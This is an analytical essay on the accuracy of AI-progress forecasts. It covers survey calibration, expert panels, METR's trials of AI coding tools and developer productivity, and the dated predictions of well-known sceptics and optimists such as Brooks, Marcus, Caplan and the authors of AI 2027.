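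These three median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Nearly all of the error came from the weapons question. Many respondents overlooked one of the two ways a model could reach the high level, which was to give useful help to someone with only basic scientific training. They also doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, the other way to reach that level, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. OpenAI rates its own models, so the outcomes depended partly on how cautious the company was.

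The largest error was on revenue. Annualised revenue is a company's recent income projected over a full year, so it is higher than the year's actual income when the company is growing fast. Some respondents may have confused the two, but among the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full-year total. The starting figure was also out of date, because its OpenAI component was from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A respondent who started from that figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion.

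Revenue is a rough measure of adoption, since a few heavy users can account for much of it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slower than progress in capabilities. In this survey, forecasters who expected very fast progress were about right on several capabilities but underestimated revenue. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because companies can pay for AI long before they reorganise their work around it.

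Respondents overestimated public concern about AI. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some who gave much higher figures had expected job losses or worries about AI safety to attract more attention. Epoch AI compares this overestimate with economists' complaint that technologists exaggerate the importance of their technology. The survey included no questions about robots, where the physical world might slow progress more than it does for software.

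### Were the respondents too certain?

Respondents could also give an 80% range for each numerical answer.

| Question | Ranges given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five tests, about 81% of the group's 80% ranges contained the outcome, so the group was well calibrated. For the last two questions, which were about AI's effects on society, only about 65% did, so the group was too certain. It also had less data to work from on those questions.

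These percentages are less precise than they look. All 149 ranges for RE-Bench were scored against a single outcome, so they are not independent tests of calibration, and a slightly different result could have moved dozens of them from right to wrong. Only about four in ten of those who answered the test questions gave a range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher test scores. The second group was slightly more accurate over one year on the five tests, with an average accuracy score of 0.059 against −0.014, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). It is also tiny, since accuracy scores on the survey's leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2.

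Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still put HLMI decades away, because they think tests miss most of what matters in real work. A year's test scores therefore can't settle the disagreement between Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland. Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that HLMI is several decades away, while Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects it much sooner. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think can be learned from tests about progress towards HLMI.

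### Why this is an imperfect test of newcomers

The survey compared respondents' dates for HLMI, but Epoch AI's analysis doesn't compare the scores of junior and senior respondents, so it can't show whether newcomers did better or worse than people with 20 years' experience. To find out, researchers would need to ask both groups the same questions and score their answers separately.

The newcomers who responded were also unusual, because AI Digest found respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most of them probably followed AI news closely, and some were accomplished forecasters. A student who has just discovered chatbots might have answered very differently. The survey also didn't record which methods people knew, and this can't be inferred from when they entered AI, since someone who started in 2021 may have studied logic and planning at university and a veteran may have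 spent 20 years on neural networks.

Another difficulty is that the table reports medians. The tournament showed that a group's median can be far more accurate than its typical member, so the good result for the tests is possible even if many newcomers expected far too much and many others far too little. The coverage of the 80% ranges suggests that most people who gave ranges had reasonable expectations about the tests, but only a minority gave them.

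Finally, events in 2025 may have favoured people with high expectations. If the scores had hardly moved, the same respondents would have looked far too optimistic. The survey is evidence against the strong claim that junior people who expect HLMI soon can't make sensible forecasts. It doesn't show whether newcomers expect too much over five or ten years, where fewer data and longer chains of reasoning leave more room for error.

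### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

AI very quickly overtook some of the LEAP panel's forecasts. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

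This is a serious miss, but the hard section had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five. When the survey began, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 increased the number of problems solved by at least one AI system by only two.

With so few problems, luck can affect the score. A model that could solve a fifth of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. If five such models took the test with independent results, the chance that at least one reached 33% would be about 59%. The problems also change over time, so a later model could score lower than GPT-5.2 without being worse. But the institute will count the best score, so the answer for 2026 cannot fall below 33%. The median expert failed to allow for either a record score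 reached by luck or faster progress.

The panel's forecasts for METR's test have fared better so far. They are forecasts of the 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. For the end of 2026, the public had forecast 3 hours, experts 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5 hours. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on 8 May, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

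That result exceeded the public's forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months left. It appeared three days before the survey closed, so a few panellists may have known about it. Unless progress stops, all three medians will be too low.

The experts' longer forecast, 8 hours by 2030, looks harder to defend. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030 would mean one doubling about every three years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the related 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A forecast this low needs a good reason to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power, and the experts may have one.

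The panel's forecasts may also become hard to score, because METR's test may not measure better models accurately. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours on the 50% standard were unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos had already reached that level.

### Forecasting when AI will forecast better

LEAP participants also predicted when AI would become better at forecasting than superforecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this human benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

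Superforecasters had been the most cautious group about mathematics and reading tests, yet they expected the fastest progress at forecasting, the task they know best. Perhaps they saw that much of their work consists of finding information and checking past frequencies, which a computer can do quickly. People who understand a task well don't always think it will be hard to automate.

In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Parity here means that the two are statistically indistinguishable, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The panel's question was about beating the superforecasters, so this result doesn't settle it, but AI came close well before all three groups' median dates. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others finished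 second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that a new round of human forecasts would only restart a flawed comparison, and cites Metaculus's finding that professional forecasters had beaten LLMs by a large margin in all of its quarterly competitions. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but even *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with a company that builds AI forecasters, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

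Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Many questions about AI progress are conditional, because the answer depends on how much companies invest or whether governments restrict training. Superforecasters had excellent records on ordinary questions before 2022 and still underestimated LLMs, so AI forecasters will need to be scored on AI progress itself.

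## A trial in which programmers misjudged how much AI helped them

In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, but the tools had slowed them down. This is good evidence that people can overestimate how much AI currently helps them, even when they use it themselves. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of progress, and AI coding tools have improved a great deal since the trial.

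### How the trial worked

METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon test, ran the trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

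The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task, except for 25 early tasks that METR randomised in another way. The developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on the 136 "AI allowed" tasks, and no generative AI on the other 110. Their main AI tools were Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

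The developers reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on any changes that a reviewer asked for. They also recorded their screens for most tasks. For tasks with both records, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' reports and 25% by the recordings, so misreported times can't explain the result.

| Source | Change in working time with AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
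|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The raw averages showed a larger slowdown of 34%, but the "AI allowed" tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

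log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% means β was about 0.17.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Because the true effect could be close to zero, the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that they misjudged the effect, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving they believed AI had given them.

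Machine-learning experts and economists were too optimistic by almost the same amount, so knowing more about AI neither helped nor hurt their forecasts much. Both groups' forecasts were further from the truth than those of the developers, who knew the projects.

### Why experience didn't correct the error

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some idea of where AI would help most, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. But they were wrong about its average effect on their speed.

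One reason is that nobody sees the same task done both ways. A developer who finishes a bug fix in 70 minutes with AI can't know that it would have taken 60 without. Comparing different tasks doesn't help much, because each developer completed only about 15, and the forecast times without AI had a standard deviation of more than an hour. With about eight tasks done with AI and about eight without, the two average times would typically differ by around half an hour through chance alone. The slowdown was only about 20 minutes on a typical task, so a developer could easily have missed it.

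This explains why the developers didn't notice the slowdown, but not why they believed in a speed-up. A possible reason is that people judge time partly by how hard they have worked, so an easy 70 minutes can feel shorter than a difficult 60. One developer said work with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference, and Becker and colleagues call the evidence on this point unclear. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it besides speed.

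People may also notice the typing that AI saves more than the work it adds, because the code appears in seconds while the added work comes in small pieces. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers with access to AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. That would be about nine minutes of a 71-minute task, not counting time spent writing prompts. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again without it.

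The trial didn't test any of these explanations for the misjudgement. The developers may have remembered their earlier forecasts, or assumed that AI had saved them time because they had so often heard that it does. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by asking people, as soon as they finish each task, to estimate without a clock how long it took and to rate how hard it felt.

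### What the slowdown doesn't show

The trial had a small sample of sixteen programmers, and they worked in conditions that were hard for AI. They knew their projects so well that AI could tell them little that was new, and much of what they knew was not written down where the AI could read it. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had often done before. A programmer starting a small project in an unfamiliar language might have saved a lot of time with the same tools.

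Inexperience with AI may have mattered too. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although those who had were slowed about as much as the rest. At first, only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours of experience with it, and that person was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had used it for more than 100 hours. Adding this person's results reduced the experienced group's apparent speed-up from about 25% to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether practice helps.

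Becker and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to most developers or to later AI systems. Anyone who cites the 19% slowdown to describe AI in 2026 is relying on a measurement of tools that are well over a year old.

### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither interval rules out that AI had no effect.

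METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving across all ten is 22%, but if the developer doesn't submit the last two to the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%.

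The refusals don't prove that AI saves time, since developers in the first trial liked using AI even when it slowed them down. But that trial also suggests that developers can tell roughly which tasks AI helps with most. If so, they were probably holding back the tasks that AI would have sped up most, and METR is right to think that the true speed-up is larger than its estimates. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

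METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### Speed and value

Developers' estimates of the benefit are now much higher. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on the wording of the question.

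Gains in speed and value can differ because people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them faster. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. The researcher worked ten times as fast, but might never have made the chart without AI, and it may hardly improve the project. Epoch AI treats its estimates of the time AI saves engineers as an upper limit because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

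Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may have corrected a real bias or overcorrected. The sample is also unlikely to be representative, because only about 2% of people replied to METR's emails.

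### More code than finished software

Records of programmers' output avoid the problem of self-reports, but someone has to choose which output to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a program. By April 2026, the number per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times as many.

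Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who had not yet started gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

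The extra code also made more work for reviewers. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review became much more common. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this figure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its gain is probably larger than most companies could expect. In its older projects, the estimated gain was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits the METR trial's result for large, mature codebases.

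Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a wider gap between activity and finished products in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

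| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with one stage, finished output is

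Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it. If both start at 1, Y is 1. Multiplying the code by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises finished output to only 1.24, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it to 1.26. Further gains would have to come from more human effort or from AI that can take over the checking.

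The count of releases may understate the benefit, because a project that publishes a new version every month could put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often. But Demirer and colleagues also found that total use of new apps didn't rise in four app marketplaces, even though developers were publishing more of them. Many of the extra apps had few or no users, perhaps because they were poor or because people hadn't found them yet.

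A large increase in code can still mean a substantial gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that AI coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. He assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, but the GitHub figures give some reason to doubt this. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

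### Present benefit and future progress

The METR trial shows that people can be too optimistic about how much AI helps them now. It doesn't show that the programmers were overconfident in the technical sense, because they gave single estimates, not ranges or probabilities. It also doesn't show that they expect AI to improve too quickly, since a belief about AI's present benefit, like willingness to use it, is not a forecast.

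People who overrate current AI can underrate its progress. Suppose a programmer believes that AI cut a one-hour task to 48 minutes in 2025, when the task actually took 71 minutes with AI. By 2026 better tools have cut it to 36 minutes, and the programmer now judges this correctly. The programmer will think the time has fallen by a quarter, when it has fallen by about half. Overrating current AI can also make people overrate its progress. Someone who wrongly thinks that AI already does half of a programmer's job may expect it to do the other half soon.

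AI can do well on benchmarks without helping programmers much, which may be why experts could underestimate its scores and still overestimate its usefulness. In early tests by Becker and colleagues, AI agents working alone could often write the main part of a solution to tasks from some of the trial's projects, but they usually left out things like documentation and tests. Such an agent would do well on a benchmark that checks only whether the main function works, but a developer would still have to finish the code before the project would accept it.

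Someone's report of being twice as fast with AI is therefore weak evidence of how useful AI is, and even weaker evidence of how fast it is improving. In METR's spring 2026 survey, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable and expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, which could show whether they report that gain, but only an experiment or a record of their work could show whether they are right.

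## The records of well-known sceptics and optimists

Famous forecasters of AI progress have mixed records. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did much better on self-driving cars than the executives who promised them, while the economist Bryan Caplan bet against AI doing well in exams, and an AI got an A three months later. But most well-known remarks about AI can't be scored. Comparing forecasters fairly means counting only claims with a date and a checkable condition, using their original wording, and considering who judged the result.

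This rule excludes remarks from both sides. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Hiltzik, 2024) reports that Brooks warned in January 2024 that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". Two years later he complained that hype had reached a peak, but his earlier warning was too vague to be proved wrong. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" the next year. His prediction had a date but no agreed test, so an outside review, *2025 in AI predictions*, could only call it "mostly false".

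### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave an earliest possible year for most of them and a latest year for a few, and he listed some events that he did not expect before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) thinks that his predictions have held up "pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall.

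Predicting only the earliest date for an event is safe, because the forecaster is right even if the event happens decades later or never. Only one of the 18 predictions in Brooks's table on cars also has a latest date. Someone who had written "not before 2040" for all 18 would have an equally good record so far.

Brooks's dates were still useful in 2018, when many people expected much faster progress. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none has come true. He chose and judged the forecasts himself, but a more generous judge would still find that most of them failed.

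His most doubtful success is his prediction that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary places in a major US city before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it as driverless, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. A power cut in December 2025 showed that this help matters. So many cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that replies came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. But passengers were riding with nobody at the wheel, so an independent judge could reasonably call the prediction wrong.

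Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In his summer update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he agreed to count services with remote help and still expects to be right. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned ten by the end of 2026, so it would need five times as many a year later to prove him wrong. He settled this prediction and six others before their dates, leaving 19 open.

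His record on robots is strong. He thought a laboratory might demonstrate a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house in 2025 at the earliest, and one that can get around an ordinary cluttered home in 2026. He has not seen a demonstration of either.

His record on AI software is harder to assess. Five of his 14 predictions about robotics and AI concern what academics, journalists or investors would say, such as press stories that the era of deep learning was over. Another was that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks counts this as a success because of LLMs, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But LLMs are deep-learning models, so on the original wording this looks more like a miss.

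He was stricter about conversation. He had expected products by 2025 that could keep track of long-term context and avoid repetitive patterns. He judged that LLMs met only the second condition, so he marked himself as too optimistic. His strict definitions tend to make progress look slower, so his predictions of delay score better and his other predictions score worse.

### Marcus and LeCun

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publishes predictions every year. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) made 25 for 2025 and marked some "high confidence". One was that AGI would not arrive that year. Another was that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about AI in 2027. The second prediction is easier to check because it refers to a fixed list and gives a number.

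He counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. He had also given himself seven out of seven for 2024, but those predictions included modest profits and no massive advance, which a friendly judge and a hostile one could easily mark differently. His first prediction for 2026 is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. He doubts that many people would publicly disagree, so being right would be little evidence of skill.

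Some of Marcus's criticisms have held up less well than his forecasts. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, written more than three years after the release of GPT-2 in 2019, he showed GPT models failing easy word problems and blamed their lack of world models. LLMs have since solved research-level mathematics problems. Marcus described a real weakness and didn't say when it would end, so this doesn't count as a failed forecast. But readers who took the failures as a sign of slow progress in mathematics would have been badly wrong.

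LeCun's best-known statements also lack dates. Brown University (2026) reports that he sees LLMs as essentially a dead end, but gives no result that would show him to be wrong. In March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun* episode, he was describing the systems of the time rather than making a forecast when he pointed out that AI couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours or clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can.

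LeCun made one checkable claim in an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022. He argued that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, so a model trained on text would never learn this, however powerful it became. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun was wrong that the information wasn't in the text at all, although correct answers may not prove that a model understands physical objects or could clear the table.

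### Caplan's bet

After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 at even odds (*AI Bet!*, Caplan, 2023). Caplan must give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five. Caplan marks the papers, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who may exclude an unfair exam.

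Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. A technology can fall far short of its promoters' claims and still pass an economics exam, so this figure doesn't answer the question he bet on, even if it is correct. A reader objected that anyone who relies on it will miss every technology that transforms the world. If one technology in 20 succeeds, a sceptic who gives each a 5% chance is calibrated and gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0475, but can't tell which one will succeed.

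Three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan, 2023). Caplan first thought that his blog post had entered the training data, so he tried an exam from a new course, and GPT-4 got the top mark (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). He was marking against his own financial interest, so his verdict is more convincing than a forecaster's praise for his own predictions.

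These results don't settle the bet, which depends on six exams. Barnett (2023), in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, marked GPT-4's answers to the first exam himself and also gave them an A, but he wasn't sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that it scored only 4 out of 90 on questions from a course at the University of Rochester. LLMs have improved greatly since then, so Caplan will probably lose.

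### Hinton and the companies

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, then added that it might take ten. Almost ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Software can match them at finding some diseases in scans, so his claim about capability was partly right, but his advice was wrong. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis and was wrong about the timing.

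Tesla and Waymo are both optimistic about self-driving cars, but only Waymo kept its promises for 2025. According to Brooks, Tesla's chief executive announced in October 2025 that the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. A month later he was talking about doubling a fleet that had started at 30. He also hoped to expand to six other cities in 2025, but none had the service when the year ended. Waymo promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so.

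### The grading of *AI 2027*

Optimists rarely test their own predictions as thoroughly as the AI Futures Project did in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The scenario *AI 2027* describes how AI might automate programming and then become superintelligent by the end of 2027. For each measurable prediction about 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario predicted that a change would take six months and it took nine, the pace was 67%. Overall, they found that change was happening at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 put it at about 75%.

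| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion for that company | June | October |
| Its lead over American competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged over categories to stop these from dominating. A simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They chose to report the least flattering of the three figures and explained why.

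The result for METR's time horizons also depends on which forecast they are compared with. Progress was 66% as fast as the team's originally published graph predicted, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model. If forecasts should be judged as they were first stated, 66% is the fairer figure.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but these predictions deserve less weight. They admit that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written principles, was already true when they published it. One reader also objected that they never defined how often a model must be updated to count as "frequently" updated.

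A pace of 65% doesn't mean that the authors' probabilities were wrong, because the more details a story has, the less likely it is that all of them will happen. Lifland explained on episode 50 of AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, even if particular details were unlikely. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

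If AI progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario would then have been too optimistic by a year or more, but much closer than the median LEAP expert's forecast of AGI in 2050.

Kokotajlo's earlier essay shows that someone who expects fast AI progress can also underestimate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. The blog's praise for the rest of the essay deserves some caution because the blog's writer helped write *AI 2027*. Similar praise from Narayanan and Kapoor is stronger evidence because they disagree with Kokotajlo's outlook.

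### Do sceptics do better on the physical world?

These cases suggest that sceptics predict progress well for machines that act in the physical world and badly for language, mathematics and code. But they may instead be better at predicting adoption than capability, since predictions about self-driving cars are mostly about widespread use and predictions about LLMs are mostly about test results. The table separates these two explanations.

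| | Tests and demonstrations | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Caplan expected too little on exams, and LeCun on questions about objects. *AI 2027* was too high on SWE-bench Verified. | *AI 2027* was slightly too low on revenue. Hinton expected too much in radiology. |
| Physical machines | Brooks correctly expected no early demonstration of a delivery robot. | Executives expected too much of self-driving cars. Brooks was mostly right. |

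Laboratories have not demonstrated the delivery robot, and revenue from AI software has not disappointed the optimists. If slow adoption were the only obstacle, both should have happened by now, so this evidence favours the distinction between software and physical machines. Radiology is a counterexample, because reading a scan is a software task and radiologists still kept their jobs. Perhaps this is because they do much more than read scans and because hospitals have to be careful about mistakes.

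Physical technology isn't always slow. Brooks was surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose cumulative launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. Faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain why the optimists' forecast for that benchmark was wrong.

People who take AI seriously have also underestimated software progress. Ajeya Cotra built a detailed model of when transformative AI might arrive. A comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's post quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing power, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Five years of improvement would make the same computing power 3.7 times as effective at the first rate and 243 times as effective at the second. Cotra had said she was least sure of her figure for algorithms.

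The pattern comes from a few famous cases, and people can find some pattern in any small set of cases. Predictions that are still open would test it better. Marcus expects household robots in 2026 to be "all demo and very little product", and Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. The head of one robot company expects humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030. If the sceptics are right about robots but wrong in new predictions about mathematics and code, the hypothesis will look much stronger.

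### Why a good record doesn't prove calibration

Suppose two sceptics each say that five things won't happen by the end of the year, and one of the five happens. The first sceptic privately gave each prediction an 80% chance of being right, so we should expect one mistake in five. The second was 99% sure of each one. If that confidence were justified and the events were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance of any mistake. The first sceptic looks calibrated and the second overconfident, but their public records are identical because both just said "won't".

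A perfect record on a few predictions would be weak evidence of someone's accuracy. Someone whose predictions are right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting five out of five. To distinguish reliably between people who are right 80% and 90% of the time, we would need about 85 independent predictions from each. Few public figures have made that many with clear dates and conditions.

Marcus's 16 out of 17 also leaves his true success rate for such claims uncertain. Even if every verdict is correct and the predictions are independent, a standard 95% interval for that rate runs from about 71% to almost 100%. We don't know which rate in this range he meant by "high confidence". But the predictions aren't independent, because one large advance in LLMs could have made several of them wrong at once. His success rate also depends on how hard the predictions were.

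Bets show a little more about what people believe. Caplan and Barnett each accepted even odds, which showed that they thought they had more than a 50% chance of winning. But they could have accepted with 51% or 99% confidence, so the bet can't show whether either was calibrated.

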